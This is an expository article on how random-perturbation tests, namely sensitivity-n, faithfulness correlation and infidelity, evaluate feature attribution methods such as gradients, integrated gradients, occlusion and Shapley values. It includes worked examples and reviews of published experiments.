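# Infidelity, sensitivity-n and other random-perturbation tests of attribution scores

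## What attribution scores claim and how a perturbation test checks them

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, the attribution score, as a measure of how much that feature contributed to the output. The features may be pixels, words or the fields of a loan application. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an experiment with six methods and four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

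Random-perturbation tests are one way to choose among attribution methods. Such a test changes the input at random, uses the attribution scores to predict how much the model's output will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proposed sensitivity-n, and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) proposed infidelity. Both are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the model's behaviour on a given input.

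Looking at the heatmap cannot replace these tests. If it highlights the background of a photograph, the explanation may be faulty, or it may correctly show that the model relies on backgrounds. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people cannot reliably tell these cases apart. Their review found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

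### The model score, the baseline and five methods

An attribution explains one number, the model score. For a classifier, this is the probability of the predicted class or its logit (the raw value before the network converts its outputs into probabilities). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies that the class stays fixed when the model runs on other inputs. If the network classifies a damaged picture of a dog as a cat, the test still uses the score for "dog".

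Measuring a feature's contribution requires some idea of the output without that feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the evaluator replaces it with a reference value, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this with the way people assign blame by imagining the cause absent. They use a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text. Other common choices are the average input and a blurred copy of the image. None of these baselines is neutral. For example, a black baseline leaves an already black pixel unchanged, however much the model relies on it.

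Five methods recur in the literature on these tests.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, whose weights show directly which pixels matter. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which consists of the partial derivatives of the model score with respect to each pixel. The paper keeps only their absolute values, but a test that predicts rises and falls in the score also needs their signs.

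**Gradient × input** multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. With a baseline of zero, the product estimates how much the feature's whole value added to the output, assuming the slope stays constant between the input and zero.

**Integrated gradients**, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, drops that assumption. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the feature's change in value from baseline to input. In practice this takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

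**Occlusion-1** replaces one feature with its baseline value and takes the drop in the model score as that feature's attribution score. This requires one run of the model per feature.

The **Shapley value** comes from game theory. It measures how much the output changes as each feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value, one feature at a time. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders of switching. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so in practice people sample a few.

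Small functions show how much these methods' scores can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. They also use the minimum of two numbers, and Sarpong and Commey use a product. The table gives the scores for each function, with a baseline of zero.

| Function and input | Change from baseline | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion-1 | Shapley value |
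|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

In the last row, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, because x₁ determines the minimum along the whole path. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly because the minimum stays at zero until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

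### Local and baseline-oriented scores

In the first row of the table, the gradient is zero even though the feature produced the entire output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect. Ancona and colleagues draw a distinction that allows a milder reading, in which the gradient is a correct answer to a different question.

Their example is a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

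C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. These are local attributions, which give the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The next dollar should therefore go to the second investment, regardless of how much is already invested in each.

Suppose the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 from the second. These are baseline-oriented attributions, which measure how much each feature moved the output from its value at the baseline, here zero. They rank the first investment far above the second, the reverse of the local ranking, and both rankings are right. In a linear model, the other four methods all return the same two values.

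Ancona and colleagues call the second kind "global", which can be confusing because elsewhere in the field a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. By that definition all five methods are local, since each explains a single prediction.

The distinction matters for testing because each test needs a particular kind of score. Sensitivity-n adds up the scores of the removed features, so it needs baseline-oriented scores. Infidelity in its basic form multiplies each score by the amount its feature changed, so it needs local scores. If a test that only adds scores is given the gradient, the predicted fall in capital from removing the second investment is 10 dollars, but the actual fall is 10,000. Yeh and colleagues therefore say that the two kinds "should be compared separately".

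### Completeness

Baseline-oriented scores invite an obvious check on the bookkeeping. If each score is a feature's share of the change in output, the shares should add up to the whole change:

sum of all attribution scores = f(input) − f(baseline)

This property is called completeness, though other authors call it efficiency or summation to delta. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when people use the model's score as a quantity, for example to set an insurance premium.

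Integrated gradients produce scores that add up to the total change in output by construction. On a short step along the line from baseline to input, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of the partial derivative times the distance that feature moved. Adding up the steps gives the total change, and each feature's score is its part of that total. Shapley values also add up to the total change. If features are switched from their baseline values to their actual ones in any order, the successive changes in output sum to the total, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. Occlusion-1 scores can fail to add up to the total change. In the product example, removing either feature alone reduces the output to zero, so both features get a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the actual change.

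Completeness is a weak guarantee, though, because it is only one equation, no matter how many features there are. In the investment model, scores of 57,500 and 57,500 satisfy it, and so do scores of 105,000 and 10,000. A test can distinguish the two pairs only by removing some features and leaving others in place.

### Ranked deletion and random perturbation

The older kind of perturbation test uses the explanation to choose what to remove. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, treat a heatmap as a ranked list of locations in the image. They replace the highest-ranked square of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, record the model score, and repeat with the next square until they have replaced 100, about 16% of the image. If the classifier relied on the highest-ranked squares, the score should fall steeply at the start.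 They report the average fall over all the steps and across 5,040 images per dataset.

Gradient heatmaps did badly, and on one of the three image collections they did worse than removing squares in random order. Samek and colleagues gave two reasons: that collection differed from the classifier's training images, and the gradient "targets a slightly different problem". The second reason is essentially the distinction between local and baseline-oriented scores.

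Ranked deletion and its reverse, insertion, which adds features back in order of importance, use only the order of the scores. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write both curves as functions of the ranking alone. They then train a neural network to produce rankings that do well on both curves, by repeatedly picking a random number k and rewarding the network when the top k features are enough to reproduce the model's output. For the investment model, scores of 105,000 and 10,000 give the same deletion curve as 105,000 and 104,999, or as 105,000 and minus 10,000. The order is enough if the user only wants to know where to look first, but these tests don't check claims about how much a feature mattered or in which direction.

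Random-perturbation tests check those claims by drawing changes to the input from a fixed rule, the perturbation distribution, that does not depend on the scores. Shanklin and colleagues, who describe eight criteria in a common notation, contrast this with ranked tests, where the attribution determines which features are disturbed. In infidelity and in faithfulness correlation, a close relative of sensitivity-n that removes subsets of one fixed size, the attribution is used only to predict the change in the model's output. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore be tested against exactly the same altered inputs and observed changes. If only the second investment is removed, the distorted score of 104,999 differs from the true fall by almost 95,000 dollars.

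A catalogue of evaluation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, puts sensitivity-n, infidelity and several relatives in one group. Some members zero out features singly or in small groups, others take subsets of a fixed size, and infidelity can disturb all features at once. They also differ in how they compare predicted with observed changes:

- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs of predicted and observed changes follow a straight line.
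- Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and observed changes, and is zero only when every prediction is exact.

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged, while squared error penalises the doubling. Either measure can mislead if the test is applied to the wrong kind of score. For the gradient of the investment model, a test that adds up scores predicts falls of 1.05 and 10, but the actual falls are 105,000 and 10,000. Because the larger prediction goes with the smaller fall, the correlation over these two removals is −1, the worst possible, even though the gradient is correct.

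The results of both families of test depend on what replaces a removed feature. For deletion and insertion, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this replacement, called the baseline. Both families also face the off-distribution objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised against ranked deletion. An image with pixels removed may not resemble anything in the network's training data, so the model score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

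### Three uses of the word "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has three different meanings in this literature. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a two-part axiom. Part (a) requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. The gradient violates part (a) in the ReLU example.

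Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed together.

Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, measures robustness as the largest change in the explanation when the input moves within a small radius. It does not compare the scores with the model's output. Lower max-sensitivity is better, whereas for sensitivity-n a higher correlation is better. A method that returned the same scores for every input would explain nothing but still achieve the best possible max-sensitivity, which is zero.

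## The case for correlation over random subsets: sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed sensitivity-n because they distrusted the usual way of choosing among attribution methods, which was to look at the heatmaps. They argued that people favour the heatmap closest to their own expectations, which penalises a method that correctly describes a network working in an unexpected way. They wanted a numerical test, and thought they first had to decide what the scores are for. In their view, baseline-oriented scores should predict how the output changes when features are removed, including when several are removed together.

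### Two explanations of a handwritten zero

In their example, a convolutional network had to recognise a zero from MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion-1 did not. A person comparing the heatmaps would probably prefer integrated gradients, because its map is less scattered and an empty centre is a sensible reason to call a digit a zero.

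Ancona and colleagues then ran a ranked deletion, setting pixels to zero one at a time in the order given by each method. Pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the pen stroke, so setting a background pixel to zero changed it to mid-grey. The occlusion-1 order changed the output faster for roughly the first 20 pixels, and the integrated gradients order changed it faster after that.

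They concluded that the two methods measure different things. A single blank pixel in the centre may matter little while its neighbours still show the hole, so occlusion-1, which removes pixels one at a time, gives these pixels almost no attribution. Removing many of them together removes the hole, and the output drops. Integrated gradients changes all the pixels together along its path from the baseline, so it can capture this joint effect. This was a conjecture based on one image, and they designed sensitivity-n to test it systematically.

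### The property, and why no method has it in full

An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the scores of the features in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to the baseline)

Ancona and colleagues use a baseline of zero throughout. With n = 1, the equation requires each score to equal the output change from removing that feature alone. Occlusion-1 defines its scores this way, so it satisfies sensitivity-1. With n = N, the total number of features, the only subset is the full set, and the equation becomes completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies by construction.

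The property is much harder to satisfy between these two ends. According to Proposition 4 of the paper, occlusion-1, integrated gradients, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the given task. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back through the network. LRP passes the output back, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed.

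One direction is easy to check. In a linear model f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_N x_N + b, all five methods give feature i the score aᵢxᵢ. Setting any group of features to zero removes their terms from the sum, so the output falls by the sum of their scores, whatever the size of the group.

For the other direction, the proof takes two features whose joint removal changes the output by an amount that differs from the sum of their separate changes. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal the change from removing that feature alone. Sensitivity-2 requires the two scores to add up to the change from removing both, so the scores cannot satisfy both conditions.

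The proof assumes that every non-linear model contains such a pair, which isn't quite true. For example, f = x₁² + x₂² is non-linear, but at the point (3, 1) occlusion-1 and integrated gradients both give scores of 9 and 1, which predict the effect of every removal exactly. Gradient × input gives 18 and 2, which do not, so the proposition still holds as a statement about all five methods together. For a single method, the relevant condition is additivity, meaning that the features' effects add up, even if each effect is non-linear.

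Ancona and colleagues explain the problem as a lack of degrees of freedom. Three features have only three scores, but those scores must add up correctly for seven groups: three single features, three pairs and the full set. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with one score, and about 10²³⁶ groups. The equations for single pixels already determine every score. The remaining equations hold automatically if the model is additive. Otherwise, no attribution method that gives each pixel one score can satisfy them all. The section on assuming additive effects works through an example.

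### From a property to a measurement

Since realistic networks rule out a perfect result, Ancona and colleagues measure how closely each method approaches it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take one input and compute the attribution scores for the class of interest.
2. Choose a size n and draw 100 random sets of n features, giving every feature the same chance of selection.
3. For each set, add up the scores of its features. Then set those features to zero, run the model, and record how far the output falls.
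4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 falls.
5. Repeat for about 1,000 inputs and average the correlations. Do this for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of all features.

Plotting the average correlation against the number of removed features gives a curve for each method. In colour images, the three channels of a pixel count as one feature, so the evaluator adds their scores and removes them together. In text, each word is a feature, and the evaluator removes it by setting its whole embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network) to zero. The evaluator samples features uniformly because the test assumes no prior knowledge of how they relate to one another. The test therefore applies to any kind of input, but the pixels removed from an image are scattered across it.

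### What the 2018 experiments found

The 2018 published version of the paper applies the procedure to four datasets. On MNIST, it tests a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four activation functions. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it uses a simple convolutional network with 80.5% accuracy. For larger photographs, it uses Inception V3, a deep network that classified 95.9% of the 1,000 test images correctly. For text, it uses film reviews from the IMDB dataset, which a shallow network and an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the words in order) each classify as positive or negative with 87.3% accuracy.

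In all the experiments, the correlation for occlusion-1 was highest at n = 1 and fell steadily as n grew, though on the simpler models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized groups of pixels. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features. They prefer integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features, and these methods are also much faster to compute than occlusion-1. This agrees with the handwritten zero example, where the better method depended on how many pixels were removed.

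The curves also showed where one method can replace another. DeepLIFT closely matched integrated gradients on most tasks, with less computation. The two differed on the LSTM, which multiplies internal signals together. DeepLIFT loses completeness in such networks, and the paper advises against using it there. LRP gave the same scores as gradient × input when the network used only ReLU activations, and failed when the activations were sigmoid or softplus functions, whose value at zero is not zero.

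On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods tied, and their correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. Proposition 4 explains this if the network is nearly linear, meaning that each word raises or lowers the sentiment score by about the same amount regardless of the words around it. The choice of method makes no difference on such a model, so equal scores are the correct result.

On Inception V3, by contrast, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Their heatmaps looked noisy, with positive and negative scores alternating over short distances.

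### Faithfulness correlation and its single-feature forerunner

Many later evaluations use a simpler version of the test, with one value of n instead of a whole curve. In an early example, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed one feature at a time, measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlated the drops with the relevance scores. This measure, known as the faithfulness estimate, corresponds to sensitivity-n at n = 1, so occlusion-1 achieves a perfect correlation if it uses the same model score and baseline. A high value therefore shows that a method's scores resemble those of occlusion-1, but it doesn't show that they predict the effect of removing several features together.

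Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the test to support a new type of network. Its output is built from a sum of terms, each a feature (or a learned concept) multiplied by a coefficient, and the coefficients also serve as the explanation. They remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero instead of replacing pixels with black or an average colour, and they regard this as more reliable. This method also favours their own network, because deleting a term from a sum changes the sum by exactly that term.

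Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, extended the idea to groups and defined faithfulness correlation. The evaluator fixes a subset size and a baseline, then correlates the summed scores with the output changes over random subsets of that size. The definition doesn't specify the baseline, which may be an input for which the model's output is close to zero, the average of the training data, or a replacement produced by a generative model. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate of the correlation over all subsets.

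They tried the measure on three datasets of tabular records. On the two smaller ones, census data and measurements of iris flowers, the best method was a regression-based estimate of Shapley values, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.68. The iris data have only four features, so there are just six pairs to remove. On the third dataset, intensive-care records used to predict sepsis, the results varied with the settings:

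| Method | 10 features, zero baseline | 10 features, average baseline | 20 features, zero baseline | 20 features, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values by regression | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.59 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | **0.63** |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
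| DeepLIFT | **0.84** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A different method scores highest in each of the four columns. In the last column it is the plain gradient, a local score that was not designed to be summed this way. The top two rows are estimates of the same Shapley values, yet they differ by 0.28 in the first column, so the choice of estimator can matter as much as the choice of method. A single correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the subset size and baseline.

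The experiment also departs from the definition, which uses the change in output. Bhatt and colleagues report correlating the average score of the replaced features with the logits of the altered test points. Logits differ between records for reasons unrelated to the replaced features, which may explain some of the instability.

### What the correlation ignores

The correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. When every subset has the same size, it also does not change if the same constant is added to every score, because this shifts all the sums by the same amount.

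Suppose a model is additive and removing its three features lowers the output by 3, 2 and 1, respectively. An explanation gives them scores of −1, −2 and −3. Every sign is wrong, as if each feature lowered the output. For the three possible pairs, the true falls are 5, 4 and 3 and the predicted falls are −3, −4 and −5, so the correlation is 1.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proves the general rule for scores of training examples, and the same algebra applies to input features. In a random subset of fixed size, every feature has the same chance of being included, and every pair of features has the same chance of being included together. The covariance of two sums over the subset is therefore a fixed multiple of the covariance of the two underlying lists of numbers, and this multiple cancels in the correlation. If the model is additive, the correlation over all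 subsets of a given size equals the ordinary correlation between the scores and the features' true effects.

The result does not depend on the subset size, so on an additive model the sensitivity-n curve would be flat, apart from sampling noise, for every attribution method. A curve that rises or falls with n is therefore a sign of interactions between features, where their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Occlusion-1 scores equal the separate effects exactly, so the whole decline that Ancona and colleagues observed for that method must come from interactions.

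The same rule weakens their argument that images contain negative evidence, meaning pixels that count against the predicted class. They based this partly on signed scores reaching correlations close to 1, but adding a large constant would make all the scores positive and leave those correlations unchanged. Their other evidence, that removing some pixels in the deletion experiment made the output rise, is sound.

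The faulty explanation above violates completeness, since its scores add up to −6 and the true total is 6. The correlation cannot detect this, because at n = N there is only one subset, and a correlation requires at least two different points. So the measurement does not test completeness, even though completeness is a special case of the property of sensitivity-n. One way to take the size of the scores into account is to measure the squared error instead, as infidelity does.

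*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* states the general condition that the correlation is defined only if both the sums and the output changes vary from subset to subset. It is undefined for a heatmap that gives every pixel the same score, and for a gradient that is zero everywhere because the output has levelled off.

Very sparse explanations can run into the same problem by chance. Suppose a heatmap marks 10 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224 by 224 photograph. If the test draws 100 subsets of 10 pixels each, then about four times in five no subset will contain a marked pixel. All the sums are then zero, so the correlation is undefined.

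### Large images: tiles and segments

Photographs of this size can make it hard to compare any attribution methods by sensitivity-n. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that adds noise inside a network to find which regions of the image the network needs. The paper compared this method with existing ones by sensitivity-n on two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, again with 100 subsets for each of 1,000 images. When individual pixels were removed, every method scored in the lowest tenth of the scale, and the methods were hard to tell apart.

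They then removed square tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, and the scores rose to about 30% of the scale. Tiling reduces a standard photograph from 50,176 units to 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Their own method scored highest once more than about 2,000 pixels were removed. For small n, a version of occlusion that removes the same 8 × 8 tiles did best. Its attribution scores are by definition the output changes that the test measures, so its perfect result there is little evidence of its quality.

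Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, proposed a variant called Seg-Sensitivity-n. It uses a standard segmentation algorithm to divide the image into segments based on its content, removes random sets of segments, and correlates the output changes with the segments' scores. To compare its stability with that of the original, they computed both measures 100 times on each of 256 images. They then calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each image by dividing the squared mean of the 100 results by their variance. The segment version had a much higher ratio on three collections of large photographs (ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Places-365) and a slightly higher one on smaller images.

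Gevaert and colleagues attribute the weakness of the original sensitivity-n to the number of possible subsets, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so that 100 subsets become a poorer sample as images get larger. This cannot be the main reason, because the sampling error of a correlation depends on how many subsets the evaluator draws and hardly at all on how many exist. With 100 draws and a true correlation near zero, the error is about 0.1 for small and large images alike.

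The more likely cause is that the correlation itself shrinks. Gevaert and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that removing a single pixel takes away very little information if the surrounding pixels are intact. Random sets of pixels also cover the object and the background in similar proportions each time, so one subset differs little from the next. Removing whole tiles or segments produces larger and more varied changes in the output, which leaves more variation for the scores to predict.

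For a single large photograph, a pixel-level correlation of 0.05 with an error of 0.1 is mostly noise. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the error to about 0.003, which is small enough to rank methods even when all their scores are low. Using more subsets per image would also reduce the error, but it would require more runs of the model.

With coarser units, the test no longer checks how a method distributes its scores within a tile or segment, so a blurry heatmap can do as well as a detailed one. In addition, Gevaert and colleagues score a segment by averaging its pixels' scores, whereas sensitivity-n would sum them. A large segment and a small one with the same average then lead to the same predicted change, even if the large one has ten times as many pixels.

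### Use in 2026

Researchers still report these correlations, usually alongside other measures. *NObSP* (2026), which presents a new attribution method, uses faithfulness correlation only for tabular data. For image heatmaps, it deletes whole regions instead, because the maps are too coarse for a test that alters single pixels.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) applies faithfulness correlation to photographs. Its method searches for groups of pixels that act together and scores each group. The paper relies mainly on a form of ranked deletion and uses faithfulness correlation as a supplementary check. It compares six methods on four networks and two image collections, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs.

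Most of the ImageNet correlations lie within 0.06 of zero, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.15. Chance alone would produce roughly this much spread on single images with about 100 subsets each. Integrated gradients scores slightly below zero on all four networks. H-Sets on the ResNet network stands out, with a correlation of 0.25.

Mehrotra and colleagues overstate their results when they write that H-Sets consistently outperforms all the other methods on this measure. On DenseNet, another method scores higher on both image collections, with 0.059 against 0.034 on ImageNet and 0.144 against 0.029 on the bird images. On MobileNet, H-Sets leads on ImageNet by 0.021 to 0.020, but the spread is above 0.1, so the gap is far too small to count as a win.

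## The case for squared error: infidelity

Yeh and colleagues saw two drawbacks in sensitivity-n. The test only allows setting some features to a fixed baseline value, whereas an evaluator may also care about noise in the input or about several possible baselines. The correlation is also hard to optimise, so it can rank existing explanations but gives little help in constructing a better one. They proposed infidelity, which accepts any random perturbation the evaluator considers meaningful and replaces the correlation with a mean squared error.

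### The formula

The infidelity of an explanation is

INFD = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where

- x is the input and f(x) is its model score;
- φ is the list of attribution scores, one per feature;
- I is the perturbation, a list of random amounts, one per feature, that the evaluator subtracts from the input;
- I·φ is the predicted fall in the model score, which multiplies each attribution score by the amount its feature changed and adds up the products;
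- f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall;
- E is the average over perturbations drawn from the perturbation distribution.

In the investment model from the first section, suppose a perturbation takes 2,000 dollars out of the first investment and 500 out of the second. With the gradient as the explanation, the predicted fall in the output is 1.05 × 2,000 + 10 × 500 = 7,100 dollars, which matches the actual fall. Because the model is linear, the gradient predicts the effect of every perturbation exactly, so its infidelity is zero. Changing the second investment's score to 9 would make the prediction 500 dollars too low, and the average would then include a squared error of 500² = 250,000 for this perturbation.

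Lower infidelity is better, although Shanklin and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher values mean greater faithfulness. Infidelity is in squared units of the model score, so a model whose output varies widely tends to produce larger values than one whose output barely changes, even if the explanations are equally good.

### Which perturbations count as meaningful

The definition leaves the perturbation distribution open. Yeh and colleagues suggest five kinds:

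- Replace the whole input with a fixed baseline, so that I = x − x₀. Nothing about this perturbation is random.
- Replace only a subset of the features with their baseline values. With a baseline of zero, these are the changes that sensitivity-n uses.
- Replace the whole input with a noisy baseline, which is x₀ plus Gaussian noise.
- Replace the whole input with a baseline drawn at random from several candidates.
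- For images, replace a square patch at a random position.

The noisy baseline is meant to address a weakness of completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output from one exact reference point. Neither the input nor the baseline is usually that precise. With a noisy baseline, an explanation does well only if its scores add up to approximately the right change for many reference points around the original one.

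The square patches address the problem that made pixel-level sensitivity-n uninformative on photographs. Removing a square takes away information that the neighbouring pixels cannot supply, and there are far fewer possible squares than subsets of pixels. The experiments used squares from 1 × 1 to 10 × 10 pixels on MNIST, up to 15 × 15 on CIFAR-10, and from 10 × 10 to 30 × 30 on ImageNet.

Other researchers use much smaller changes. *FRInGe* (2026), which introduces a variant of integrated gradients, measures infidelity using 50 Gaussian perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02. Sarpong and Commey point out that different distributions produce different metrics, since Gaussian noise tests the response to noise and sparse perturbations test the removal of features.

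The difference is easy to work out for very small noise. Over a short enough distance, the model is nearly linear, so the actual fall is close to I·∇f, where ∇f is the gradient. If the noise is independent for each feature and has standard deviation σ, infidelity is then approximately

σ² × (squared distance between φ and ∇f)

This kind of test mainly measures how closely an explanation resembles the gradient. The same explanation could have low infidelity on it and high infidelity under square removal, so an infidelity value means little unless the perturbation distribution is also given.

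### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Minimising infidelity is an ordinary least-squares problem. Each perturbation is a data point, the change in each feature is a predictor, and the fall in the model score is the outcome. The attribution scores are the regression coefficients, and there is no intercept.

Write Δ for the actual fall, f(x) − f(x − I). Setting the derivative of E[(I·φ − Δ)²] with respect to each score to zero gives

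E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[I Δ]

Here I Iᵀ is the square table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the changes in features i and j. If the average of these tables has an inverse, the solution is unique:

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ]

The vector E[I Δ] measures how strongly each feature's change is associated with the fall in the output. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for features that tend to change together, so that one feature's score does not include another's effect.

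As an example, suppose the model is x₁ · x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the evaluator sets the first feature, the second, or both to zero, each with probability one third. The output falls by 1 in all three cases. By symmetry, the two scores that minimise infidelity are equal, and the equations reduce to 3φ = 2, so each feature gets ⅔. This lies between the scores from occlusion-1, which gives each feature 1 and predicts the single removals exactly, and the Shapley value, which gives each ½ and predicts the joint removal exactly. The infidelity is 1/3 for occlusion-1, 1/6 for the Shapley value and 1/9 for the optimised scores. No pair of scores can bring it to zero, because removing both features lowers the output by 1, while the drops from removing each one alone sum to 2.

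Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues states the same solution in a different form. Since the actual fall equals I multiplied by the average gradient along the line from x − I to x, they substitute that average gradient into the formula:

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ IG(I)]

IG(I) is integrated gradients with baseline x − I, without the final multiplication by the change in each feature. "On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" compares the optimal explanation to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. The optimal explanation likewise averages integrated gradients over many perturbations, weighted by I Iᵀ.

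The matrix E[I Iᵀ] has no inverse if the perturbations leave some combination of scores untested. A fixed baseline is the extreme case, because it gives only one equation for all the scores. Black pixels cause the same problem on MNIST if the baseline is also black, because no perturbation tests their scores. In these cases, many explanations share the lowest infidelity, and the evaluator needs another rule to choose among them.

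Yeh and colleagues use two standard remedies. The pseudo-inverse selects the solution with the smallest scores overall, and adding a small number to each diagonal entry of the matrix pulls poorly determined scores towards zero. A noisy baseline avoids the problem because independent noise in every feature makes the matrix invertible.

The matrix's size is a further obstacle, since a matrix with a row and a column for each pixel of a standard photograph has about 2.5 billion entries. For ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues therefore merged the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks, which made the matrix 16 times smaller. They estimated the optimal explanations from 20,000 random perturbations per image.

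### Existing methods as special cases

Propositions 2.2 to 2.5 show that several familiar methods minimise infidelity, each under a different perturbation distribution.

| Perturbation | Explanation with the lowest infidelity | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole input with a fixed baseline | Any that satisfies completeness | 0 |
| Change one feature by a tiny amount | Gradient | Approaches 0 |
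| Set one feature to zero | Occlusion-1 | 0 |
| Set a random subset to zero, with Shapley weights | Shapley value | Above 0 unless effects add up |

The first three follow almost directly from the definition.

With a fixed baseline, the only perturbation is x − x₀, and infidelity is zero exactly when the predicted total equals f(x) − f(x₀), which is the completeness property (Proposition 2.2). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore both have zero infidelity, as does any list of numbers with that total.

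If the perturbation changes only feature i, by ε, the prediction is εφᵢ. It is exact when φᵢ equals the fall in the output divided by ε, and this ratio approaches the partial derivative as ε shrinks to zero (Proposition 2.3). If the perturbation instead removes the whole value of feature i, the prediction is xᵢφᵢ. It is exact when it equals the fall in the output from removing that feature alone, which is the feature's occlusion-1 score (Proposition 2.4).

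The Shapley value takes more work, because the perturbations remove several features at once. In Proposition 2.5, the probability of removing a particular set of k out of d features is proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of size k. Summed over all the sets of one size, the weight is (d − 1)/(k(d − k)), which is largest when the evaluator removes very few features or nearly all of them. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the test removes a single pixel about 196 times as often as it removes exactly half the image. The proof relies on a known result about KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by weighted regression.

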